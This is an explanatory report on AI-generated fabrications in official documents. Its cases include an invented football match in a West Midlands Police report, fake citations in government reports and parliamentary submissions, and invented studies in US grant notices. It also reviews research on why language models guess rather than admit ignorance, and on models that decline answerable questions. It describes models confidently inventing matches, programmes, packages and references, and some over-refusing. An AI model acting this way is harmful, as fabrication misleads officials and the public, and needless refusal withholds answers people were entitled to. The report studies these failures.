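On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, with no visiting supporters. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on public events, had decided on 16 October to allow them no tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended this, mainly because of disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024.

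The decision caused a national controversy, and the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing. The police report, for a meeting on 24 October, stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, confirmed in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, that there was no such match.

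The police took weeks to explain the error. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, first attributed it to "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he told the MPs that his force did not use AI and had found the match through a Google search. But another member of the force told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford confirmed this to the committee on 12 January. The MPs concluded that he had not intentionally misled them, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence.

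The invented match can't have caused the original ban, since it first appeared in a report eight days later. However, the chair had described the 24 October meeting as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the group was supposed to rely on that report. The committee found that other material from an AI search had reached the group in a police letter of 10 October, six days before the ban, but it did not identify which of the letter's claims came from AI.

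Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, and most of the others exaggerated real events. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police and official Dutch reports recorded one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. The police also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed. Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. Guildford later called the higher figure a "professional assumption", so at least one error seems to have been human.

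Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police assessment, and the MPs agreed. This probably helps to explain why nobody questioned the match, which was the easiest error to check. UEFA, which organises European club football, publishes its match results, so failing to find the match there would have almost proved that it was invented. But some of the report's contents never went through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

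The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had no confidence in Guildford, citing the denial of AI use among other failings, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). He stepped down the same month, as the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reports. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The criticism also covered the exaggerated account of Amsterdam and the failure to consult local Jewish representatives, so the AI error was not the only reason for these consequences.

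### Invented scandals and a missing wind farm

In 2023, a group of Australian accounting academics sent a parliamentary inquiry a submission about the large consultancy firms. One of the academics had used Google's Bard chatbot, which invented scandals. The submission falsely linked KPMG to a wage-theft scandal at 7-Eleven and falsely claimed that Deloitte was being sued over the collapse of the building company Probuild. The firms objected, and the academics admitted using Bard and apologised. The companies were real, and some had been involved in other controversies, which would have made the false accusations more believable.

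In iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*, Senator Richard Colbeck describes a submission to a joint committee of both houses. Parliament published the submission, which later had to be withdrawn. This is probably the same case that press accounts often call a Senate submission.

A more recent Australian case involves many more documents. Rainforest Reserves Australia, a group that campaigns against renewable energy, cited papers in its submissions to inquiries, but their supposed publisher said the papers did not exist. The Guardian's *Queensland anti-renewables group cited nonexistent papers in inquiry submissions using AI* (2025) reported that the group's submission writer admitted using AI to help write more than 100 submissions to councils and governments since August 2024. The writer also used AI to answer the newspaper's questions. Two American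 experts said the group's claims about their work were "100% misleading" and "absurd".

The group's submissions reportedly also named government authorities and a wind farm that do not exist. These would be the kind of fabrication most relevant to policy, because a reader could mistake an invented authority for a real regulator. A wind farm should be fairly easy to check, since a large one has planning records and a grid connection. An authority may be harder to rule out because official lists of agencies are incomplete.

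One of the affected inquiries was about misinformation on climate and energy. It received 247 written submissions, some of which contained fake content generated by AI, according to *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026).

A Guardian investigation published in September 2026 found that at least 39 documents sent to Australia's parliament misrepresented scientific research or cited references that appeared to be invented, according to Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026). A professor of regulation and governance at the Australian National University warned that members of parliament could make decisions based on evidence that does not exist.

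The figure of 39 is a minimum, and it has several limits:

- It combines invented references with wrong descriptions of real research.
- It counts documents, not organisations. A single group that uses AI for a hundred submissions could account for many of them.
- It is not a rate. Thirty-nine documents would be 16 percent of the submissions to the climate inquiry alone, but a much smaller share of everything that parliamentary committees receive.
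- It does not show how many of the documents influenced a committee's conclusions.

Outside groups wrote most submissions of this kind, so the errors are not the government's. But Parliament publishes submissions on its official website, where readers may trust them more than they should.

### Invented studies in government reports

Governments and their consultants have also published invented references. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) covers five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official or quasi-official documents. The table describes five prominent cases, including two reports by the consultancy Deloitte.

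| Document | What was wrong | Who found it | AI use | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft national AI policy | At least 6 of 67 references did not exist | Journalists | The minister considered it the most plausible explanation | The minister withdrew the draft |
| A report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 26 of 492 footnotes were faulty | University researchers in Germany | ENISA admitted using AI for minor editing | ENISA acknowledged the errors |
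| The US government's report on children's health, May 2025 | At least seven cited studies did not appear to exist | Journalists at NOTUS, a news site | Inferred, partly from traces of OpenAI software in web addresses | The White House blamed formatting and posted a corrected version |
| Deloitte's report on welfare penalties for Australia | About 20 errors, including invented references | A law professor | Deloitte disclosed it in the reissued report | Deloitte refunded part of its fee |
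| Deloitte's health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | At least four references were false | Journalists at The Independent, a local news site | Deloitte admitted using AI for a few citations | Deloitte promised corrections but defended its findings |

About 9 percent of the South African references were invented, and about 5 percent of ENISA's footnotes were faulty. These shares are not directly comparable with the estimates for scientific papers, where invented references make up less than 2 percent of the total. Those estimates are averages across millions of papers, including many with no errors, while the reports in the table are known only because somebody found a problem in them. Some of ENISA's 26 faulty footnotes may also be broken links to real pages rather than invented sources.

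The Australian government paid Deloitte A$440,000 to review the automated penalties in its welfare system. Besides false references, the report contained an invented quotation from a judge, according to Above the Law's *Law Professor Catches Deloitte Using Made-Up AI Hallucinations In Government Report*. The law professor who found the quotation argued that it misstated the law to the government in a report that the government relied on. This is more serious than a false reference because an official who trusts an invented judgment could misunderstand what the law requires, whereas discovering that an academic paper is invented may remove only one piece of support for an argument.

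### The teen pregnancy notices

A more recent American case led to a court ruling. Congress funds local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy, and on 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for new grants. The notices would require every programme to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body works.

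Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, checked the seven articles HHS had cited and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that the real articles did not support HHS's claims either. For example, HHS had cited one article for a statement about teenagers' decisions, but the closest real article was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners.

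In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the judge wrote that studies cited by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) "appear either not to exist or not to support" its claims. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the pattern of errors but did not find that HHS staff used AI, and the opinion mentions no admission. The inference also relies on evidence from the plaintiffs' side that the government had not rebutted at this early stage.

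News coverage gave the citations a larger role than the judge did. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) presents the ruling as one about studies that appear not to exist. In the 61-page opinion, the citations take up part of one paragraph. The judge also found that the new rules were probably too vague, conflicted with evidence about abstinence-only teaching, and departed from earlier policy without explanation. The plaintiffs might well have won without the citation errors.

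The errors did matter to one part of the argument. By law, three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. HHS acknowledged a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", so it needed good evidence to justify the requirement, but the errors were in the citations meant to provide that evidence.

### What counts as evidence of AI use

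Failure to find a cited source does not prove that AI invented it. People copy titles wrongly, attribute articles to the wrong journal and cite pages that later disappear. Software can also fail to find real works, as it did in the first audit of survey papers about language models.

The strongest evidence of AI use is an account from someone who knows how the error arose, as in the West Midlands case. Deloitte's disclosures are slightly weaker evidence, because a company can admit using AI without saying which errors it caused. Traces of AI software in a web address, as in the children's health report, show that someone probably used AI to find or format a source, but not that the source is invented. For the HHS notices, the only evidence is the pattern of errors. Two of the articles are untraceable, which is hard to explain as a copying mistake, but a careless person could have put the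 wrong journal on the other three.

Sometimes the people responsible admit using AI but deny that it caused the errors. Australia paid for a A$3.48 million trial of technology for checking the age of social media users. The trial's report contained links to academic articles that do not exist, according to The Guardian's *Report supporting Australia’s teen social media ban appears to contain AI hallucinations*. The report's writers said they had used ChatGPT for editing, but denied that AI had made up the references. Both statements could be true. The published report cannot show where the references came from, though working notes or earlier drafts might.

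Nor do these cases show how common the problem is. Let D be the number of official documents, q the share that contain invented material, and c the chance that somebody checks such a document and publishes the result. The expected number of known cases is

D × q × c.

Ten known cases among 100,000 documents could mean that 0.1 percent contain invented material and checkers expose one in ten of them, or that 1 percent do and checkers expose one in a hundred. Nobody knows how common invented material is in any government's documents, or how often checkers expose it.

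The chance of invented material being discovered also varies widely. The football ban and the grant rules were controversial, so journalists and lawyers had good reason to check the evidence. A routine report on road maintenance would get much less scrutiny. References are easier to check than descriptions of programmes, which may be why most of the known cases involve invented studies. An invented local scheme in an uncontroversial report could easily go unnoticed.

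### Withdrawals, refunds and disclosure

South Africa withdrew its draft policy, which was the simplest response because the policy was not yet in force. Withdrawal is less effective once people have used a document to make a decision. Copies also remain in circulation and may be hard to tell from a valid official text.

Australia's parliament also publishes replies from people criticised in submissions. The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists two replies beside the submission from Rainforest Reserves Australia, one from the academic Robert Brulle in October 2025 and the other from the Australian Conservation Foundation in March 2026. This procedure helps people and organisations that a submission has misrepresented, if they find out about it. It is less useful when a submission describes something entirely invented, such as a nonexistent wind farm, because there is no owner to reply.

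Deloitte refunded the Australian government only the final instalment of its fee. The risk of a refund gives consultants a financial reason to check their work, but a small one if they can keep most of the money. A refund also depends on someone finding the errors, and in this case an outside academic noticed them after the government had already accepted and published the report.

Disclosure clauses in government contracts require suppliers to tell the client when they have used AI. The clauses are meant to help officials know what to check before they accept a report. Deloitte disclosed its use of AI in the Australian report only when it reissued it. Earlier disclosure would have given officials a reason to check the references, but would not have identified the false ones. Requiring suppliers to provide a copy of every source as well would make the check much quicker.

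British inspectors have recommended similar rules for public safety. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), they want chief constables to put quality checks on intelligence prepared with AI. They also want new guidance by the end of 2026 that tells members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify its output. West Midlands Police has gone further and barred AI from similar intelligence work.

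The football case shows the weakness of relying on bans or declarations of AI use. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not know about it at first. Someone who ignores a ban is unlikely to declare that they used AI. A rule requiring a second officer to open the source for every factual claim would probably have caught the invented match, whether or not anyone admitted using AI. It would also have caught several of the human exaggerations.

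### Court review of an agency's reasons

People affected by a US federal policy can also challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The court decides whether the agency considered the evidence and gave adequate reasons, not whether the policy is wise.

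This makes invented references a legal risk even where no rule prohibits AI. Courts judge an agency's action by the reasons it gave at the time, not by new ones its lawyers offer later. The judge in the teen pregnancy case applied this principle when government lawyers tried to soften the new requirements at the hearing. By the same reasoning, HHS could not defend the notices just by finding better studies during the lawsuit.

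In his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling, but declined to restore the grants that HHS had already cancelled. HHS could appeal but had not done so by 1 September, according to Crosscheck.

Court review is limited because someone with a direct stake has to sue and the agency's action has to be final, which would exclude most drafts and background reports. HHS could also reissue the same requirements with a fuller explanation and real evidence, if it can find any. The judge had several other reasons for his decision, so the case does not establish that invented citations alone are enough to block a policy.

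## Why does a model invent a programme instead of saying it does not know?

Language models invent programmes because they are first trained to produce likely text, even when they lack the information to get it right. Later training can teach them to decline to answer, but most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know". A familiar-looking name, or a question that assumes the programme exists, can also lead a model to answer when it should not. Researchers have tested these explanations on subjects such as athletes, songs and software packages, so applying them to government programmes is an inference.

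### Facts that appear only once

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which imitates the text of the training corpus, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that a base model that predicts its corpus well has to get some facts wrong, even if everything in the corpus is true.

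Their argument covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts the way they can work out a sum. The launch date of a small grant scheme is one example. To estimate how many such facts the corpus leaves out, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of later sightings should be of species not yet on the list.

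A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model assigns facts absent from its training data, taken together, about as much probability as they have in real text. But because the model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the far more numerous false ones, most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

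Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples, s the share of them whose question has an answer only once in the training data, E the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

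error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of programmes' launch dates, and 200 of them are the only statement of that programme's date, so s is 200/1,000, or 20 percent. A calibrated model that always answers should then get roughly a fifth of such questions wrong, provided that people ask about programmes in about the same proportions as the corpus mentions them. The errors would mostly concern programmes whose dates the corpus never gives, and the number of single mentions indicates how much is missing.

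In this example, 1,000 is the number of statements, not programmes. If the corpus instead covered 1,000 programmes, with 200 mentioned once and 800 mentioned five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements and s would be just under 5 percent.

The example gives only an expectation, because the formula needs far more data to give a guarantee. With 1,000 examples, the term containing N is about 2.4, which makes the lower bound negative and useless. With 100 million examples, the same 20 percent share and 364 possible wrong dates, the bound is about 18 percent minus δ. The bound applies to a question about when a programme began, but it is useless for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the programme exists, because they have only one wrong answer.

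The proofs also rest on idealised assumptions:

- Nobody can infer the missing facts from the others. This fits launch dates better than responsible ministries, since a model could reasonably guess that a naval repair scheme belongs to the defence ministry.
- False statements far outnumber true ones, and no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest.
- Everything in the corpus is true and stays true. Faults in real web text would add further errors.
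- The model is well calibrated, which pretraining tends to achieve. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training but less so afterwards.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound assumes only that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and that this version becomes uninformative once the corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by also assuming that the unseen statements have the same expected frequency in real text.

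### Which programmes this affects

The argument implies that models will make few errors about large national programmes, which appear in budgets, speeches and news reports, and more errors about small schemes. Kalai and Vempala mention public meeting notes as a likely source of facts that appear nowhere else, and such notes could easily be the only record of a local grant scheme on the web.

However, rare facts can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and Vempala note that most published papers appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models still do, and they suggest limited capacity as one possible reason. A model could likewise invent a programme even when the real programmes in a field are well documented.

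Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that was plausible for a computer scientist but wrong. Inventing an official document is a similar error. A dissertation title is probably harder to recall than the name of a major policy, but both follow conventions that make a false one easy to write.

A model can avoid all these errors by declining to answer, and Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The formula accounts for this through δ. If a model always declined, δ would equal the share of training examples that contain a real answer, which is large enough to cancel the bound.

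The bound explains why models start out guessing, but not why finished products still guess. To stop a model from guessing, developers have to move it away from the pattern that pretraining favours.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle remove most guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess can raise a model's score and cannot lower it.

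Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions about programmes, and each can answer 70 correctly without guessing. One declines the other 30 questions and scores 70. The other guesses, gets a quarter of the 30 right on average, and scores 77.5. The second model ranks higher even though about 22 of its answers are false.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If c is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

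c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero only when c is greater than t, so the best strategy is to answer above the threshold and decline below it. The table gives the expected score for three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 25% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
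| 0.75 | 3 | −2.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A guess with a 25 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.25 points under ordinary scoring and −2.0 points when t is 0.75. (Kalai and colleagues list the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) In the test of 100 questions, a penalty of 3 would cut the guessing model's average score from 77.5 to 10, while the cautious model would still score 70.

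"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rate an honest "I don't know" below an answer with some false details. The paper proposes changing how established benchmarks are scored, because developers could ignore a separate hallucination test while competing on the main ones. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still improves the expected score when a search finds nothing useful.

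### Is scoring the main cause?

The effect of scoring on training is less certain than the arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues did not train similar models under different scoring rules and compare how often they hallucinated. A benchmark affects a model only through the model's developers, who may choose training methods that raise the score but can also weigh other goals. Alansari and Luqman trace the causes of hallucination to six stages of a model's development, from data collection to everyday use, and evaluation is only one of them.

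Differences between models also suggest that scoring alone doesn't determine whether a model invents an answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that one group of models often declined to describe entities they did not recognise, while another group, the "fluent hallucinators", never declined. Developers of both groups could see much the same public benchmarks, so some must have found ways to encourage declining despite the scores.

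Kalai and colleagues can answer part of this objection, because in their account pretraining creates hallucinations and scoring only helps them persist. Scoring is a plausible reason for a developer to stop short of making a model very cautious. But it would take an experiment to show how much a change in scoring would reduce invented programmes.

Some evidence suggests that telling a model not to guess is not enough to stop it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. This is a single example from 2025, but it shows why an official shouldn't rely on adding "do not make anything up" to a question.

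### Signals for known and unknown names

To decline at the right time, a model needs some way to distinguish names it has information about from names it does not. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals that make this distinction in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

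The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components. Some components were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one component was active for the real film title "12 Angry Men" and another for the made-up title "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these components affect behaviour by changing their strength and asking the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined almost every time when they strengthened the "unknown" signal, and much less often than normal when they removed it. Strengthening the "known" signal had a smaller effect overall, but led the model to invent details about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

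Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a signal for known entities switches that default off. Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan because his name activates the signal, and declines when asked about the unknown name Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the signal artificially, Claude replied that Batkin played chess.

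Anthropic found that the signal can also misfire without any intervention when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Once the default is off, the model produces a plausible answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

A misfire of this kind could explain some invented policy details. The made-up scheme from the earlier example, the "Harbour Readiness Skills Programme", has a name made of familiar words, and a question about it might also name the real Ministry of Defence. Either could make the scheme seem known. But Ferrando and colleagues did not test agencies or programmes, and Anthropic's examples concern people.

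*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) comes closer to government. It links individual neurons to particular entities and lists six organisations, including the European Union and the White House, rating the match as trustworthy for both. Because these names are so common, the result is weak evidence about how models represent a minor agency, and it does not concern invented agencies.

### A signal does not guarantee a refusal

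A model can still answer when its internal activity clearly indicates that a name is unknown to it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models, called Bielik, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before the models had produced any of their answers, the better of two simple measures of their internal activity could distinguish a famous name from an invented one at least 95 percent of the time.

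Yet the models declined only twice and hedged once across 2,520 answers about athletes, 840 of which were about athletes who did not exist. The signal was also a poor guide to accuracy. Even the largest model gave fully correct answers about only 19 of the 42 famous athletes, although the marking was strict and some answers failed because of a length limit. By analogy, a model could recognise a real agency and still get its budget wrong.

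More recent models also show false recognition. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 percent of made-up names. Some of those names may resemble real people's, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models invent biographies. Still, the result means that asking a model whether it recognises a programme is an unreliable check.

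Signals inside a model may be more useful than its account of what it recognises. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model generates text. They work on models with up to 70 billion parameters and outperform methods based on the model's uncertainty. Outside users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see this activity, so the company would have to run the classifiers.

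### Questions that assume a programme exists

The question "When did the Harbour Readiness Skills Programme begin?" is harder for a model than "Is there a Harbour Readiness Skills Programme?" because it presupposes that the programme exists and asks for a date. The programme does not exist, so any date would be wrong, but it would fit the form of the question. Kalai and Vempala give a similar example, a sentence that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which cannot be completed truthfully.

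*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about the meaning, date and place of 62,411 supposedly nonexistent concepts. In one template, the question is when a concept "was first identified", which implies that somebody identified it. A few of the concepts may be real, but these are probably obscure, since none appear in Dolma, a large collection of text for training models.

Scoring may matter less when a question asks about a programme that does not exist, because a test can give full marks for "there is no such programme" even if it gives none for "I don't know". But a model gets little reward for questioning a premise if nearly every question in its training and tests has a valid one. This may help to explain why models so rarely declined the gov.uk questions, all of which had answers.

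In the software development benchmark *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named software packages that do not exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible or contradictory. A further 91 requests closely resembled these but were possible. The models wrote ungrounded code for 54 percent of the impossible requests and correctly declined 31 percent.

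Invented programmes are like invented software packages because both have plausible names and logic alone cannot rule out either. When asked about the nonexistent package "@secure-io/sanitize", MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate in the study, described it as a Microsoft product and gave instructions for installing it. Attributing a false programme to an invented ministry could make it more convincing, as the Microsoft attribution could for the package.

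Larger models were much better at spotting impossible tasks than at spotting invented names. For requests that were impossible in theory, the hallucination rate fell from 84 percent among models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32 percent among those with at least 80 billion. For nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88 to 61 percent. A model can sometimes work out that a task is impossible, but it can't determine by reasoning alone whether somebody has published a package or launched a programme.

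The wording of the request also mattered. Models caught 86 percent of misspelled package names but produced code for 94 percent of correctly spelled fictional ones. Presenting the task as routine work instead of a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points. Dasu and colleagues gave each request only one framing, so this figure compares different requests, but they assigned the framings essentially at random.

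If the same pattern holds for policy, asking a model to draft a briefing on a named programme would be riskier than asking whether the programme exists. The user could ask about existence first, though the model could still wrongly say yes. The rates do not transfer to policy requests, because Dasu and colleagues designed their requests to fool models, tested only models with downloadable weights, and used another model to judge the results. That model's verdicts matched human labels in 130 of 138 cases.

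### Training models to decline

Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about things it has no information on. Anthropic describes its training against hallucination as relatively successful but imperfect. Google reported that training examples that encouraged refusals improved Gemma 2's factuality scores, a result Ferrando and colleagues cite. However, a model trained to refuse may also decline questions it could have answered correctly.

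Of the 12 models in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without intervention. It declined 73 percent of questions about unknown Polish entities, but also 24 percent of those about well-known ones.

How often the model declines questions unnecessarily depends on what people ask. Suppose 90 of 100 questions concern well-known entities and 10 concern unknown ones. At these rates, the model would decline about 22 questions about well-known entities and 7 about unknown ones, or roughly three it should have answered for every one it was right to decline. If the questions were evenly split, it would decline 12 about well-known entities and about 36 about unknown ones. The same level of caution could therefore be annoying in a general chatbot and valuable in a tool for checking obscure schemes.

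These figures probably overstate the loss of useful answers, because some of the declined answers would have been wrong. In a separate test with strict marking, only 25 percent of the answers Gemma-4-12B gave were correct, even for the most popular entities. Brzezinka did not compare the model before and after abstention training, so the results do not show the effect of that training.

Brzezinka adjusted the model's internal familiarity signal and could raise refusals about well-known entities from 24 to 100 percent, or cut refusals about unknown ones from 73 percent to zero. Making the model more cautious overall did not solve the problem, because adjusting the signal changes how readily the model declines but does not give it better information about which names are real.

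More training on relevant text may improve the signal. It correlated much more strongly with the popularity of Polish people and cities in models with extra Polish training than in Gemma-4 or Qwen3. In one model, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 after further training on Polish text. Training on more text from a particular government might similarly help a model distinguish familiar programmes from obscure ones, but Brzezinka tested only people and cities.

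Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which teaching a model new information in post-training reduced hallucinations at first but increased them later. Adding a list of recent programmes to the training data may therefore not prevent a model from inventing others.

The coding benchmark shows that too little caution is also common. Only one of 1,547 responses to the possible requests was a wrongful refusal, even though the models failed to decline most of the impossible ones. Those models could probably have declined more often before users lost many good answers. However, refusal counts don't include every lost answer. MiniMax-M3 used its whole output limit on reasoning for 28 of 361 requests and gave no answer. Five of them remained unanswered even when the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens (small pieces of text).

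## How good is the public web as a record of what governments do?

The public web is an incomplete and often outdated record of what governments do. Official sites supply only a small part of the text that language models learn from. In one large sample of English-language pages, about 1 percent had a .gov address. Government pages disappear, old notices stay online beside their replacements, and many reputable news sites now block AI companies' crawlers. These problems can lead a model to repeat false or outdated claims, but a model can also invent a programme it has never read about.

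### How much training text is official

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 490,000 English-language pages from the archive's crawls between January 2021 and July 2026 for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Their published counts add up to 4,618 pages (about 0.9 percent) on .gov addresses and 289,955 (59 percent) on .com addresses.

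The .gov count misses many official pages because other countries' governments use other addresses, such as government.nl in the Netherlands. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) describes a collection of government websites in which only 67 percent had a dedicated government domain. Some spam sites also imitate .gov addresses, according to *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus. Two of the researchers therefore checked every domain by hand.

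Defence text is much scarcer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a cleaned copy of the April 2019 crawl. Developers have used C4 to train several well-known models. US military sites supplied 33.9 million of its 156 billion tokens, or about 0.02 percent. The sites of Britain's armed forces and Ministry of Defence supplied only 1.2 million, from 2,873 pages. The website of the US financial markets regulator, the SEC, alone supplied 36 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Top AI dataset pulls data from BitcoinTalk, Steemit, and U.S. SEC*.

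Patents were the largest single source in C4, and Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers also ranked high. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues found a similar pattern across C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb in *Consent in Crisis*. The largest sources were mostly news sites, encyclopedias and social media, while the many small ones were mostly blogs, shops and organisations' own sites. Even legal text often comes through intermediaries. The private publisher Justia has two sites among C4's top 75 sources, according to LawNext's *What Makes LLM-Based AI So Smart?* (2023).

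Developers sometimes add hand-picked collections to the crawled pages, but these don't necessarily supply the official documents that the crawl misses. *Dolma* (2024) lists C4, academic papers, old books and Wikipedia among its additions, none of which is a collection of such documents.

Cleaning can also remove official material. The filters for C4 deleted every page with fewer than five sentences and every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. Almost all the lines in a budget table end without one, so the filters probably kept many press releases about programmes and lost many of the tables that show what the programmes cost.

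### Making a model forget gov.uk

A small share of the corpus can still matter if nobody else publishes the same information. Majithia and Simperl (2024), in *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, tested this by making small models "forget" roughly 20 UK government pages on welfare. The forgetting experiment in Simperl's lecture comes from this research.

Their method, called unlearning, runs training in reverse. Let θₜ be the model after t steps and L its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Each step aims to make

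L(θₜ₊₁, target) > L(θₜ, target)

L(θₜ₊₁, safe) ≈ L(θₜ, safe).

The welfare pages were the text to be unlearned. The safe text, which the model was supposed to keep predicting as well as before, came from a Wikipedia article on English constitutional law. The researchers asked five models 18 questions about British welfare and one control question about welfare in the United States, both before unlearning and after 1,000 steps of it. Majithia marked all 190 answers by hand.

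Without the official pages, the models' knowledge errors rose by 42.6 percent on average, while their fluency barely changed. Answers about mental health support for veterans and reservists did not get worse, but answers about how one benefit affects another did. To explain the difference, Majithia and Simperl counted how many of the first ten non-government results in a Google search could answer each question. The more results that could, the less the model's answers worsened without the official page. If this holds for other subjects, official pages matter most for small schemes that few other sites describe.

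The size of the effect is uncertain. American welfare is a distant control, so unlearning may also have damaged what the models had learned about British benefits from charities and newspapers. Majithia and Simperl also mistakenly marked as correct the original model's answer that Universal Credit falls by the amount of Child Benefit a family receives. Child Benefit does not count as income for Universal Credit, although it does count towards the cap on total benefits.

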